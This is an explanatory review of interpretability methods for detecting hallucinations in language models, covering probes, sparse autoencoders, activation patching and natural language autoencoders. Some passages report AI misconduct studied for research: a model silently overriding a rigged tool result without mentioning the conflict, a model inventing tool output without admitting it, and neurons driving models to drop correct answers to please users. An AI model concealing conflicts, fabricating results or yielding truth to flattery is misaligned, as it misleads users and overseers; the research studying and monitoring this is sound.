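# Interpretability methods for understanding how models detect errors and hallucinations

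## What counts as an error, and how can one look inside a model that detects it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of a document. A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or that the supplied source text does not support. Error detection is the task of deciding whether a text contains a hallucination or another kind of mistake. Researchers have built many detectors, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network between input and output, offers ways to find out what a detector's verdict depends on. The verdict might depend on something close to the truth of the text, or on incidental wording that accompanies mistakes in the test data, in which case the detector will fail once the wording changes.

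### Kinds of error

A model that writes "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" has made a false claim, which anyone can check against the facts. If a hospital letter names two drugs and the model's summary names three, the mention of the extra drug is unsupported by the letter, whether or not the patient takes it. A model that gives 17 × 24 as 398 instead of 408 has made a calculation error. Reasoning errors belong in the same category, because in both, the mistake lies in a step and can be found by redoing that step.

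*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, calls false facts "factuality hallucinations". It classes unsupported claims as "faithfulness hallucinations", along with text that conflicts with the instructions or with what the model wrote earlier. *HAD* (2025), a paper on language models built to detect hallucinations, further divides false facts into contradictions of established knowledge and fabrications that nobody can verify, such as an invented name. This distinction probably matters inside the model as well. When a model contradicts a well-known fact, its weights may still hold the correct one, and a detector could in principle use the conflict between them. An invented name has no correct counterpart, so a detector has to rely on some sign that knowledge is missing.

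Test sets define and classify these errors differently. *Mycelium* (2026), a meta-study of hallucination detection, lists six benchmarks with their own terms for an unsupported addition, such as "Baseless Information" and "Out-of-Article". Some benchmarks count reasoning errors as hallucinations, and one, ANAH, has a separate class for sentences that contain no checkable fact. A detector's score on one test set is therefore a poor guide to its score on another unless one knows which errors each contains and in what proportions.

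Detecting an error is also easier than localising it, which means finding the wrong words, claim or reasoning step. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a corpus of Arabic answers from the model Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, labels individual spans of text because one answer can combine different errors, such as a wrong name and an invented source. Factual contradictions made up 58.9% of the labelled spans and fabrications 11.1%, though fabrications rose to 28.7% in geography. Labelling each answer only as right or wrong would hide these differences and give full credit to a detector that flags a faulty answer because of a correct sentence in it.

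### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, which is higher when the text is more likely to be wrong. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong text scores higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

For example, a detector might give two wrong answers scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These answers form six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The wrong answer scores higher in every pair except the one with scores of 0.4 and 0.6. The detector therefore orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

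Acting on the scores requires choosing a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags the answers at 0.9 and 0.6. One of these two answers is an error, so precision is 1/2. The detector catches one of the two errors, so recall is also 1/2. (F1, another common metric, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here also 1/2.) If we make errors rarer by adding nine copies of each right answer, the AUROC stays at 5/6 and recall stays at 1/2, but the detector now raises eleven flags, of which ten are false alarms. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful.

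### Three kinds of detector

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a narrower task, either by adjusting all its weights or by training a small set of added ones (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). A model fine-tuned to flag errors, like those in *HAD*, can judge text from any source. If it does well, the text and the training were enough to detect the errors, so its success is not evidence that the model that wrote the text had any internal sign of them.

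A probe is much smaller than a fine-tuned reader. Researchers leave a language model's weights unchanged ("frozen"), record the vectors it computes while it reads or writes, and train a simple classifier on those vectors. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* (2026), which covers monitors for misuse, a fine-tuned classifier of comparable capability can double the cost of running a model, whereas a probe adds almost nothing because it reuses vectors the model has already computed. Unlike a fine-tuned reader's verdict, a successful probe is also evidence about the frozen model's internal state.

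The remaining family of methods uses only statistics of the model's outputs, not its internals. One such statistic, sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each token in its answer. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give 0.36. Sequence probability falls as answers get longer, and also when the same answer can be worded in several ways, because the probability is split among the wordings.

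Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, avoided the problem of wording by measuring uncertainty over meanings. They sample several answers to one question, group those that mean the same, and compute the entropy of the groups, $H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$. If all ten answers mean 1912, the entropy is 0. If five mean 1912, three mean 1915 and two mean 1921, it is about 1.03, and the original answer is suspect. As *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* points out, the method needs no retraining and works across different models. However, it needs several answers for every question, and Farquhar and colleagues offer it only for confabulations, their word for arbitrary wrong answers. If a model gives the same false date all ten times, the entropy is 0 and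 the method misses the error.

### Inside a transformer

Output statistics and written explanations may become less informative as models improve. According to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*, newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text may catch fewer problems. This is one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards monitoring internal activations. The team also needs internal evidence to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened.

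Nearly all the models in question are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the vector at each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. Neither replaces the vector. Both add to it:

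$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention output}_\ell + \text{MLP output}_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state of one token after layer $\ell$, and the running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can ask what each component contributed to it and change one contribution while leaving the others alone.

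It is easy to confuse information being present in a hidden state with the model using it. Information is present if somebody can recover it from the state's numbers, and the model uses it if changing it would change the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a state can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. An error signal that is merely present can still help flag errors, but explaining why a model rejects a false statement, or correcting the model through the signal, requires evidence that the model uses the signal.

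### The tools

A probe predicts a label such as "hallucinated" from a model's hidden state, usually by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in it. High accuracy shows that the information is present, provided the probe passes some controls. One is to train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does almost as well, the probe's flexibility explains the result. Another is to test the probe on data of a different kind from its training data, since it may have picked up something that only accompanies errors, such as rare words. Accuracy alone cannot show that the model uses the information. To test this, researchers can use amnesic probing, which deletes the probe's direction from the hidden state and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. Barez and colleagues warn against reading too much into a null result, because redundant copies of the information may preserve the behaviour.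 A positive result can also mislead, because the deletion may damage neighbouring information.

**Sparse autoencoders.** A single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a few active features from a large dictionary, then rebuilds the state from them. Its training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total activity of the features, $\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt state, $z$ lists the feature activities and $\lambda$ sets the balance. A person or another model then names each feature from the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned autoencoder, 10 to 50% of the features almost never activate, and others duplicate or absorb one another. If a feature fires on invented citations,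 the hidden state contains information about them. To show that the model uses this information, researchers have to turn the feature up or down and see how the output changes. This is a form of steering, which means altering a model's behaviour by changing its internal state.

The **logit lens** applies the unembedding matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if the model stopped there, and lists the tokens that would score highest. It is quick and needs no training, but middle layers may not store information in the format the final layer uses. Barez and colleagues class it as correlational, so it can show that information is present but not that the model uses it. The newer Jacobian lens first multiplies the hidden state by a matrix that captures how small changes at that layer affect the final one, averaged over many prompts. This brings it closer to showing what the model uses,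 but an average over prompts cannot prove that a particular hidden state caused a particular answer. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version, the J++ lens, which fits separate matrices to clusters of hidden states and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts.

In **activation patching**, the experimenter changes a model's internal activations and measures the effect on its output. Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether 12 + 7 = 20, with a logit for "no" that is 3 higher than its logit for "yes". The experimenter runs the model on the correct sum, 12 + 7 = 19, copies the output of one attention head, and pastes it into the run on the false sum. If the gap falls from 3 to 0.5, the head contributed 2.5 to the gap. This is direct evidence that the model uses that head's output, though only for this pair of inputs. Repeating the test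 over many components and connections can reveal a circuit, the small set of parts that carries out the behaviour. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for only 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

**Attribution graphs.** Patching whole heads and MLPs shows where something happens in a model, but often not what is happening. To draw an attribution graph, researchers replace the MLPs with an approximation built from sparse features, which is easier to interpret. They then calculate, for a single prompt, how strongly each active feature influences later features and the output. The graph therefore estimates how the model uses these features, and its reliability depends on the approximation. Barez and colleagues caution that the graph may capture only part of the model's mechanism. The natural way to check it is to intervene on the original model.

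### Natural language autoencoders

The newest of these tools describes hidden states in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) presents the method, which uses two language models. The verbaliser receives a hidden state and writes a description of it. The reconstructor estimates the hidden state from that description alone. Training rewards the verbaliser when the estimate is close to the original. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect recovery, the trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

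In one case, the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a code execution tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and references to incorrectness appeared only at the token where it gave its answer. An attribution graph supported the idea that the model had worked out the answer before the tool call. Features for "ends in 91", active since the question, outweighed those for "ends in 92" from the tool's output.

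The independent check was necessary because the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting broad themes over specifics, and claims that recur over several tokens over those that appear once. They found that the rate of false claims about the input stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that it grew in open models, and proposed a different training signal that curbs the growth. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can contain enough to identify a hidden state while giving a wrong account of what that state does. This seems right, and it makes the underlying difficulty one of principle. Taken alone, the method offers fallible evidence of what is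 present in a hidden state.

Showing that a model uses information also requires changing its hidden state and checking whether its output changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a half-finished rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusting related words. They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference to the model's hidden state. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme to match the edit.

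Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested the method on fabrication. They gave the small open model Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases where it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its hidden states contained phrases such as "mock license records", which suggest that the model internally represented the result as made up. But scores varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use the test to compare versions of the method.

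In a second test, Bazzani and Mossing showed the model multiple-choice questions with a misleading mark beside a wrong option, and checked whether the descriptions could reveal which of its wrong answers were due to the mark. Performance stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that hidden states may contain little information about what the model would have answered without the mark.

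## What in a model's hidden states separates hallucinated from correct text?

Most hallucination probes build on SAPLMA, which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They assembled 6,084 short statements on six topics, including cities, animals and chemical elements. They made most of the false statements by swapping in a value from another row of a table of facts, so "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" was paired with a false version giving the number as 34. They ran each statement through two models of about 7 billion parameters, OPT and Llama 2, and recorded the hidden state at the final word. They then trained a small neural network to predict from this vector whether the statement was true.

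Azaria and Mitchell tested the network on a topic absent from its training data, so it could not succeed by learning which numbers go with which elements, for example. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of statements correctly for OPT and 83% for Llama 2, compared with 50% for guessing. When they instead gave OPT a few solved examples and prompted it to judge the statements itself, its accuracy was about 54%. OPT's hidden states therefore contained information about truth that its answers did not reflect.

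### Fitting a linear probe

SAPLMA's classifier has three hidden layers, so a good score may be partly due to the classifier's flexibility. Later researchers mostly prefer a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum. Building a linear probe takes five steps.

1. Run the frozen model over a set of texts and record one vector per text at each layer, either the hidden state at the last token or the average over the tokens of the answer.
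2. Label each text 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if it is correct.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which turns the vector into a probability.
4. Repeat the fit for every layer and keep the layer that does best on a part of the training data set aside for this purpose.
5. Measure the AUROC on texts that played no part in the fitting or the choice of layer.

The logistic regression in the third step has the form

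$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers, $b$ is a constant and $p$ is the estimated probability of hallucination. Fitting means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is the label of text $i$. The sum penalises confident wrong predictions. The last term, called L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. It is important because the hidden state of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 4,000 numbers, while many training sets have only a few thousand texts. With that many weights to adjust, an unrestrained probe can fit accidents of the training texts that do not recur elsewhere.

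### The difference between class means

There is an even simpler way to find a direction that separates the two classes. Average the hidden states of the hallucinated texts to get $\mu_1$, average those of the correct texts to get $\mu_0$, and subtract:

$$\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

The score of a new text is then $\delta \cdot h$, its position along the line from one average to the other.

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and we had four correct and four hallucinated texts.

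| | Correct | Hallucinated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 3), (3, 4) | (3, 0), (2, 1), (6, 3), (5, 4) | |
| First number only | 1, 0, 4, 3 | 3, 2, 6, 5 | 0.78 |
| Second number only | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 3, 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 × first − 4 × second | 5, −4, 8, −1 | 15, 6, 18, 9 | 0.94 |

The class means are (2, 2) and (4, 2), so $\delta$ = (2, 0), and scoring by $\delta$ uses only the first number, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. The second number has the same values in both classes, so it can't separate them alone. But within each class the two numbers rise and fall together, so subtracting some of the second from the first raises the AUROC to 0.94. A correct text like (4, 3) has a high first number for a reason unrelated to errors, as its high second number indicates.

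The weights 5 and −4 come from Fisher's linear discriminant, $w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance matrix. Here each number has a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 2, so $w$ is proportional to (5, −4). A logistic regression can find a similar combination without computing $\Sigma$. For example, with $w$ = (0.5, −0.4) and $b$ = −0.7, the probability of hallucination is 0.75 for the hallucinated state (6, 3) and 0.25 for the correct state (0, 1).

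### A shift in the mean

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, found a similar pattern in real hidden states. They used three base models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) and three datasets. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, while HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial have replies in conversations. Each dataset supplies pairs of correct and hallucinated answers, and the model reads these answers rather than generating them. The two answers in a pair may differ in more than their truth, a problem that a later section discusses. The researchers tested each classifier on the hidden state at the last token using five-fold cross-validation, fitting on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth had been used for testing. The scores below are averages over all nine combinations of model and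 dataset.

| What the classifier uses | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean difference only | 0.834 |
| Mean difference and four further directions | 0.891 |
| Everything except the mean difference | 0.499 |
| Fisher's discriminant with a cautious estimate of $\Sigma$ | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression without regularisation | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression with L2 regularisation | 0.952 |

Lee and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.499 as evidence that the mean difference is necessary for detection. For a linear probe, however, the fall is mathematically guaranteed. At $w = 0$, the slope of the logistic loss is proportional to $\mu_1 - \mu_0$. If the two means are equal, the slope is zero, the fit stays at $w = 0$ and every text gets the same score. The same would happen for any two classes with equal means, so the result is little evidence about hallucination in particular.

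Two other results are better evidence that the classes differ mainly in their means. On TruthfulQA, the hidden states of correct and hallucinated answers vary by nearly the same amounts along their main directions, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. A small neural network, which could also use differences other than a shift in the mean, scored within 0.002 of the regularised logistic regression in all nine combinations.

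The difference between an AUROC of 0.834 and one of 0.952 is large in practice, since the first means misordering about one pair of texts in six and the second about one in 21. Most of what the logistic regression adds is a correction for variation that has nothing to do with errors. Fisher's discriminant, which uses only the two means and the shared covariance, closes 73% of the gap. As the toy example showed, AUROC can rise without any further difference between the classes, so the gap need not mean that the hidden states contain a second error signal that the mean difference misses. The last 0.032 may come from irregularities in how the hidden states are distributed or from regularisation working better with limited data, but Lee and colleagues do not settle which.

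### Do more complex detectors do better?

Lee and colleagues also built twelve more elaborate detectors. Some tracked how the hidden state changes from layer to layer, and others projected it onto the model's vocabulary or removed features specific to one dataset. The best of the eleven that they could test within a dataset scored 0.890. The twelfth aligns one dataset with another, so it has no such score. These results are limited evidence for simple probes, because the team designed the detectors to isolate particular properties of the signal, and several discard most of the hidden state. CLAP, a published detector that uses attention to combine information from all layers, is a fairer comparison. Trained with its original code on the same hidden states, it reached 0.928, below logistic regression on one layer.

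The findings may differ when the model writes its own answers. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) had Llama 2 7B answer questions about short passages, some of them unanswerable, and used another model's judgements as labels. Of the five detectors they trained on the hidden states, small transformers that combine layers and tokens did best. But the five did not include a regularised logistic regression on a well-chosen layer. The simplest detector averaged over all layers and tokens, which could dilute a signal that is strongest in a few layers.

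The choice of layer affects the result. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, logistic regression scored 0.918 on the last layer, 0.941 on the middle layer and 0.952 on the best layer, which was between layers 12 and 18. Neighbouring layers scored nearly as high, and averaging the five best layers raised the score to 0.954. Larger models also gave higher scores. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC at the best layer rose from 0.865 for a model with half a billion parameters to 0.979 for Llama 3.1 70B.

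A linear signal also remains after quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen at four bits per weight on a single 8 GB graphics card. Across four datasets, linear probes scored between 0.904 and 1.000, and small neural networks scored within 0.01 of them. On the three datasets of natural text, linear probes did best at layers 13 to 18 of 32 in Llama and Mistral, and at layers 19 and 20 of 28 in Qwen. The scores are probably somewhat high, because they come from the best layer and each test set had only about 80 items. Aiersilan did not run the models at full precision, so the experiment shows that a strong signal remains but not how much quantisation weakens it.

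### A few neurons or many?

If a handful of neurons carried the signal, researchers could monitor or alter those neurons and leave the rest of the model alone. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's MLP neurons are enough to predict its hallucinations. They asked six models trivia questions, ten times each, and kept 1,000 examples that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they thus worked with answers the model had written itself. For each neuron $j$ and token $t$ they measured the size of the neuron's contribution relative to the whole output of its MLP:

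$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|\text{contribution of neuron } j\|}{\|\text{MLP output}\|}$$

This measure, averaged over the words of the answer, is the input to a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, $\lambda\sum_j |w_j|$, which drives most weights to exactly zero. The "H-Neurons" are the neurons left with positive weights, so higher activity in them predicts a wrong answer.

On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. They also did better than random neurons on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, accuracy was 72 to 97% for five models but 43% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than guessing. Gao and colleagues amplified the neurons and found that the models generally became more likely to accept false premises and to abandon a correct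 answer when a user objected. They conclude that the neurons promote compliance with the user at the expense of truth, and do not just register errors.

Lee and colleagues found a more scattered signal. Their "neurons" are the roughly 4,000 individual numbers in a hidden state, not the units inside an MLP, so the two studies counted different things. A probe can work with few of these numbers, and many different selections work almost equally well. With 200 numbers, a probe recovered 98.3% of the full AUROC. With 100 chosen at random, it reached 0.840, compared with 0.919 for the best 100. When the team repeated the selection on five splits of the data, only four of the top 20 numbers appeared every time.

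An L1 penalty makes this kind of instability likely. Suppose two neurons always fire together and the probe must put a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is the same whether the probe puts all the weight on one neuron ($1 + 0 = 1$) or splits it evenly ($0.5 + 0.5 = 1$), so small chance variations in the data determine the weights. An L2 penalty is 1 for the first option and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ for the second, so the probe spreads the weight evenly.

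Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested for this problem directly by repeating the H-Neurons procedure, with stricter labelling, on Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. Detection held up. With between four and nine neurons out of 348,160, Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.974 on biomedical questions, 0.811 on trivia and 0.628 on questions from web searches. The identity of the neurons was much less secure:

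- Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron the procedure had passed over.
- Resampling the training data changed the selection considerably. The average overlap between two selections, as a share of all neurons in either, was 0.45 to 0.69.
- At most a quarter of the selected neurons ranked among the most important under an L2 penalty.
- No neuron recurred in all three datasets.

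The probe trained on web-search questions scored 0.809 on the biomedical ones, although the selections for those two datasets had no neuron in common. Both selections must have drawn on a wider pattern of activity that many neurons share. When Cavus and colleagues switched off the selected neurons, Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers had a smaller effect. This is some evidence that the model uses the selected neurons, but the team did not check whether switching them off made the model worse in general.

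*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) found that H-Neuron classifiers transfer poorly between domains. Across five models and six domains, including law, finance, moral judgement and code, the average AUROC was 0.783 when a classifier was tested in the domain it was fitted on and 0.563 in a different one. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that each domain has its own hallucination neurons. But the domains also differ in task, so some of the drop is probably due to the change of task rather than subject. In the finance data, a "hallucination" is a wrong label for a sentence's sentiment, and in the code data it is a wrong verdict on whether a program is vulnerable.

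Lee and colleagues found that the mean difference was also specific to the dataset. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. It averaged 0.12 between datasets but was 0.85 between two halves of TruthfulQA with different categories of question. Lee and colleagues suggest that different kinds of hallucination shift hidden states in different directions. The two halves of TruthfulQA also share a format and a way of writing wrong answers, however, which could explain their agreement just as well. Even with 500 labelled examples from the new dataset, Mistral's average AUROC reached only 0.703, compared with 0.931 within a dataset.

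### Probing a reader instead of the writer

Azaria and Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, and Aiersilan mostly probed models that were reading text they had not written. Observer-model detectors use this setup deliberately. One model writes an answer, a second, frozen model (the observer) reads it, and a probe scores the observer's hidden states. The detector therefore works even if the writer is a commercial system whose internals are inaccessible.

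In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect whether a source text supported the sentence that followed it. The probe used an observer model's hidden state at the sentence's final full stop. With Gemma-2-9B as the observer, it reached an F1 of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news summaries, and a probe trained on one set also worked well on the other. The team then wrote a harder test, ContraTales, in which the end of a story contradicts its beginning, as when a bald character goes for a haircut. F1 fell to 0.75 on this test, though the larger Gemma-2-27B reached 0.84. If half the endings are wrong, flagging every ending as wrong would give an F1 of 0.67.

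The news results call for some caution because other language models wrote all the hallucinations on request, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such text may have telltale patterns. They also ran the probe on a million unrelated passages and found that repetitive text got the lowest scores, meaning the least sign of hallucination. The direction may therefore partly track whether a sentence repeats earlier material or adds something new. That would help the probe catch an invented detail in a summary, but it would also lead the probe to flag correct statements that are new.

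In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) used RAGTruth rather than errors made to order. RAGTruth is a collection of answers that six models wrote from supplied documents, with unsupported passages marked by people. They averaged the observer's hidden states over the whole answer, which worked better than using a single token near its end. They then standardised the averaged values, reduced the vector to 512 components and fitted a logistic regression. Across four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894.

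Without the reduction to 512 components, the same probe fitted its training data almost perfectly but scored only 0.786 to 0.851. Stronger L2 regularisation fixed this overfitting equally well, consistent with Lee and colleagues' results. When the team accidentally fitted a probe at one numerical precision and ran it at another, the AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16, so anyone who quantises a model should refit its probe.

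Rathmayr and colleagues next tested whether the probe had merely learned the six writers' habits. When they retrained it without one writer's answers and tested it on that writer, the AUROC changed by at most about 0.02. Answer length also explained little, since the AUROC was still 0.881 among answers of similar length. When they asked the observers directly whether an answer contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was 0.418 to 0.728, well below the probe's on the same models. They used a single untuned prompt, so better wording might narrow that gap.

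An observer can detect the writer's uncertainty only through traces in the words, so its success suggests that much of the signal concerns the text, such as a mismatch between an answer and its source or between a claim and what the observer has learned. A probe that works on the writer's own hidden states may likewise be detecting the model's response to the words it has just written, rather than uncertainty it had beforehand.

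The writer's hidden states may still contain more than an observer's. Rathmayr and colleagues did not probe the writers, and two small experiments suggest that reading and writing may differ. Lee and colleagues computed a mean-difference direction from supplied TruthfulQA answers and applied it to answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had written. The AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing, and the direction that separated the model's own right and wrong answers was almost at right angles to the first. Azaria and Mitchell got better results testing SAPLMA on 245 sentences written by OPT, with an AUROC of up to 0.76, although its accuracy at the default threshold was at most 64%. A direct comparison would fit one probe to the writer's hidden states and another to an observer's, using the same answers, and test whether the first catches errors that the second misses.

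## How does a model register that it lacks the facts for an answer?

A model's hidden states could contain a sign that it never learned a fact, even though its output often doesn't show this. Understanding how a transformer recalls a fact it did learn helps explain where such a sign might come from.

### How a transformer recalls a fact

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), recall facts. The study used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. The study found that recall takes three steps.

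1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, MLPs add information about the subject to the hidden state at its last token, here "Music". They add many facts, not just the one the prompt asks for. For "Iron Man", the logit lens on GPT-2 gives words such as "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention heads carry information about the relation to the last token of the prompt, where the model will predict the next word.
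3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention heads at the last token of the prompt read the enriched subject and pick out the attribute that fits the relation.

Geva and colleagues tested these steps by blocking parts of the computation. When they stopped the prompt's last token from attending to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt, which contains the relation, reduced that probability by 35 to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. To test enrichment, they measured what share of the subject's top 50 logit-lens words appear in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut this share by about 88%, whereas switching off attention cut it by less than 30%. Extraction is also highly selective, since an attention layer moved the right attribute to first place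 from an average rank of about 1,000th in the subject's hidden state.

This pattern does not cover every correct answer. In GPT-2, an attention layer put the right word first for only 68% of the prompts. The roles of attention and MLPs also differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in Qwen-based models, early attention layers contribute more than MLPs at the subject's last token. MLPs still matter in at least one Qwen model. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single early MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to one entity. Suppressing such a neuron makes the model lose its facts about that entity but not about others. The effect was weaker and less consistent in the other models tested.

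### Where recall can fail

Any of the three steps could go wrong. If the training data said little about the subject, the early layers can add little information about it. If the relation does not reach the last token, the model may retrieve the wrong kind of fact, such as a company's founder instead of its owner. If extraction fails, the attribute is present in the hidden state but missing from the answer. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yu and colleagues (2024) attributed factual hallucinations to poor enrichment and failed extraction.

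Failure to retrieve stored facts seems to be common. In *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), GPT-4o could name almost no authors of papers with at most two citations. When it chose from a list instead, its accuracy was 79% after a correction for guessing. Some of this success may come from picking names that suit the topic, but accuracy stayed far above chance under stricter controls. Many of the author lists it invented therefore came from a failure to retrieve names it had stored in some form. A detector that looks only for missing knowledge could overlook such errors.

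A model may sometimes answer wrongly because it reaches a fact too late in its computation. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model must first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital. *Before the Word* (2026) describes an experiment by Biran and colleagues on questions of this type, in which models identified the intermediate entity in early layers but took the second step late. Copying a later hidden state back into an earlier layer, which leaves more layers for the second step, corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers.

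### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues looked for a signal of missing knowledge in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest. Then they ran sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at the last token of each name.

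To find a feature for unknown names, the researchers scored each feature by the share of unknown names on which it fires minus the share of known names on which it fires. A feature that fires on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. They calculated this score separately for each of the four kinds of entity and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest, which ruled out features that worked only for films, for example. They found a feature for known names the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

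In the smaller Gemma, the known-name feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the unknown-name feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". The features that best separate known from unknown names are in the middle layers. Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature fired on 53% of the titles and the known-name feature on 6%. Some of the titles that the unknown-name feature missed may have appeared in the training data in another context. The features' activity had almost no correlation with word probability in ordinary text, which suggests that they don't merely reflect famous names being easier to predict.

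The next experiments tested whether the chat version of the model uses these features when it decides whether to answer.

| Change to the smaller Gemma 2 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Turn up the unknown-name feature | Refusals on questions about unknown names rise to almost 100% |
| Turn up the known-name feature | Refusals on the same questions fall slightly |
| Remove the unknown-name direction from the model's weights | Refusals on the same questions fall sharply |
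| Turn up the unknown-name feature on a known name | Heads that extract attributes attend less to the name |
| Turn up the known-name feature on an unknown name | The same heads attend more to the name |

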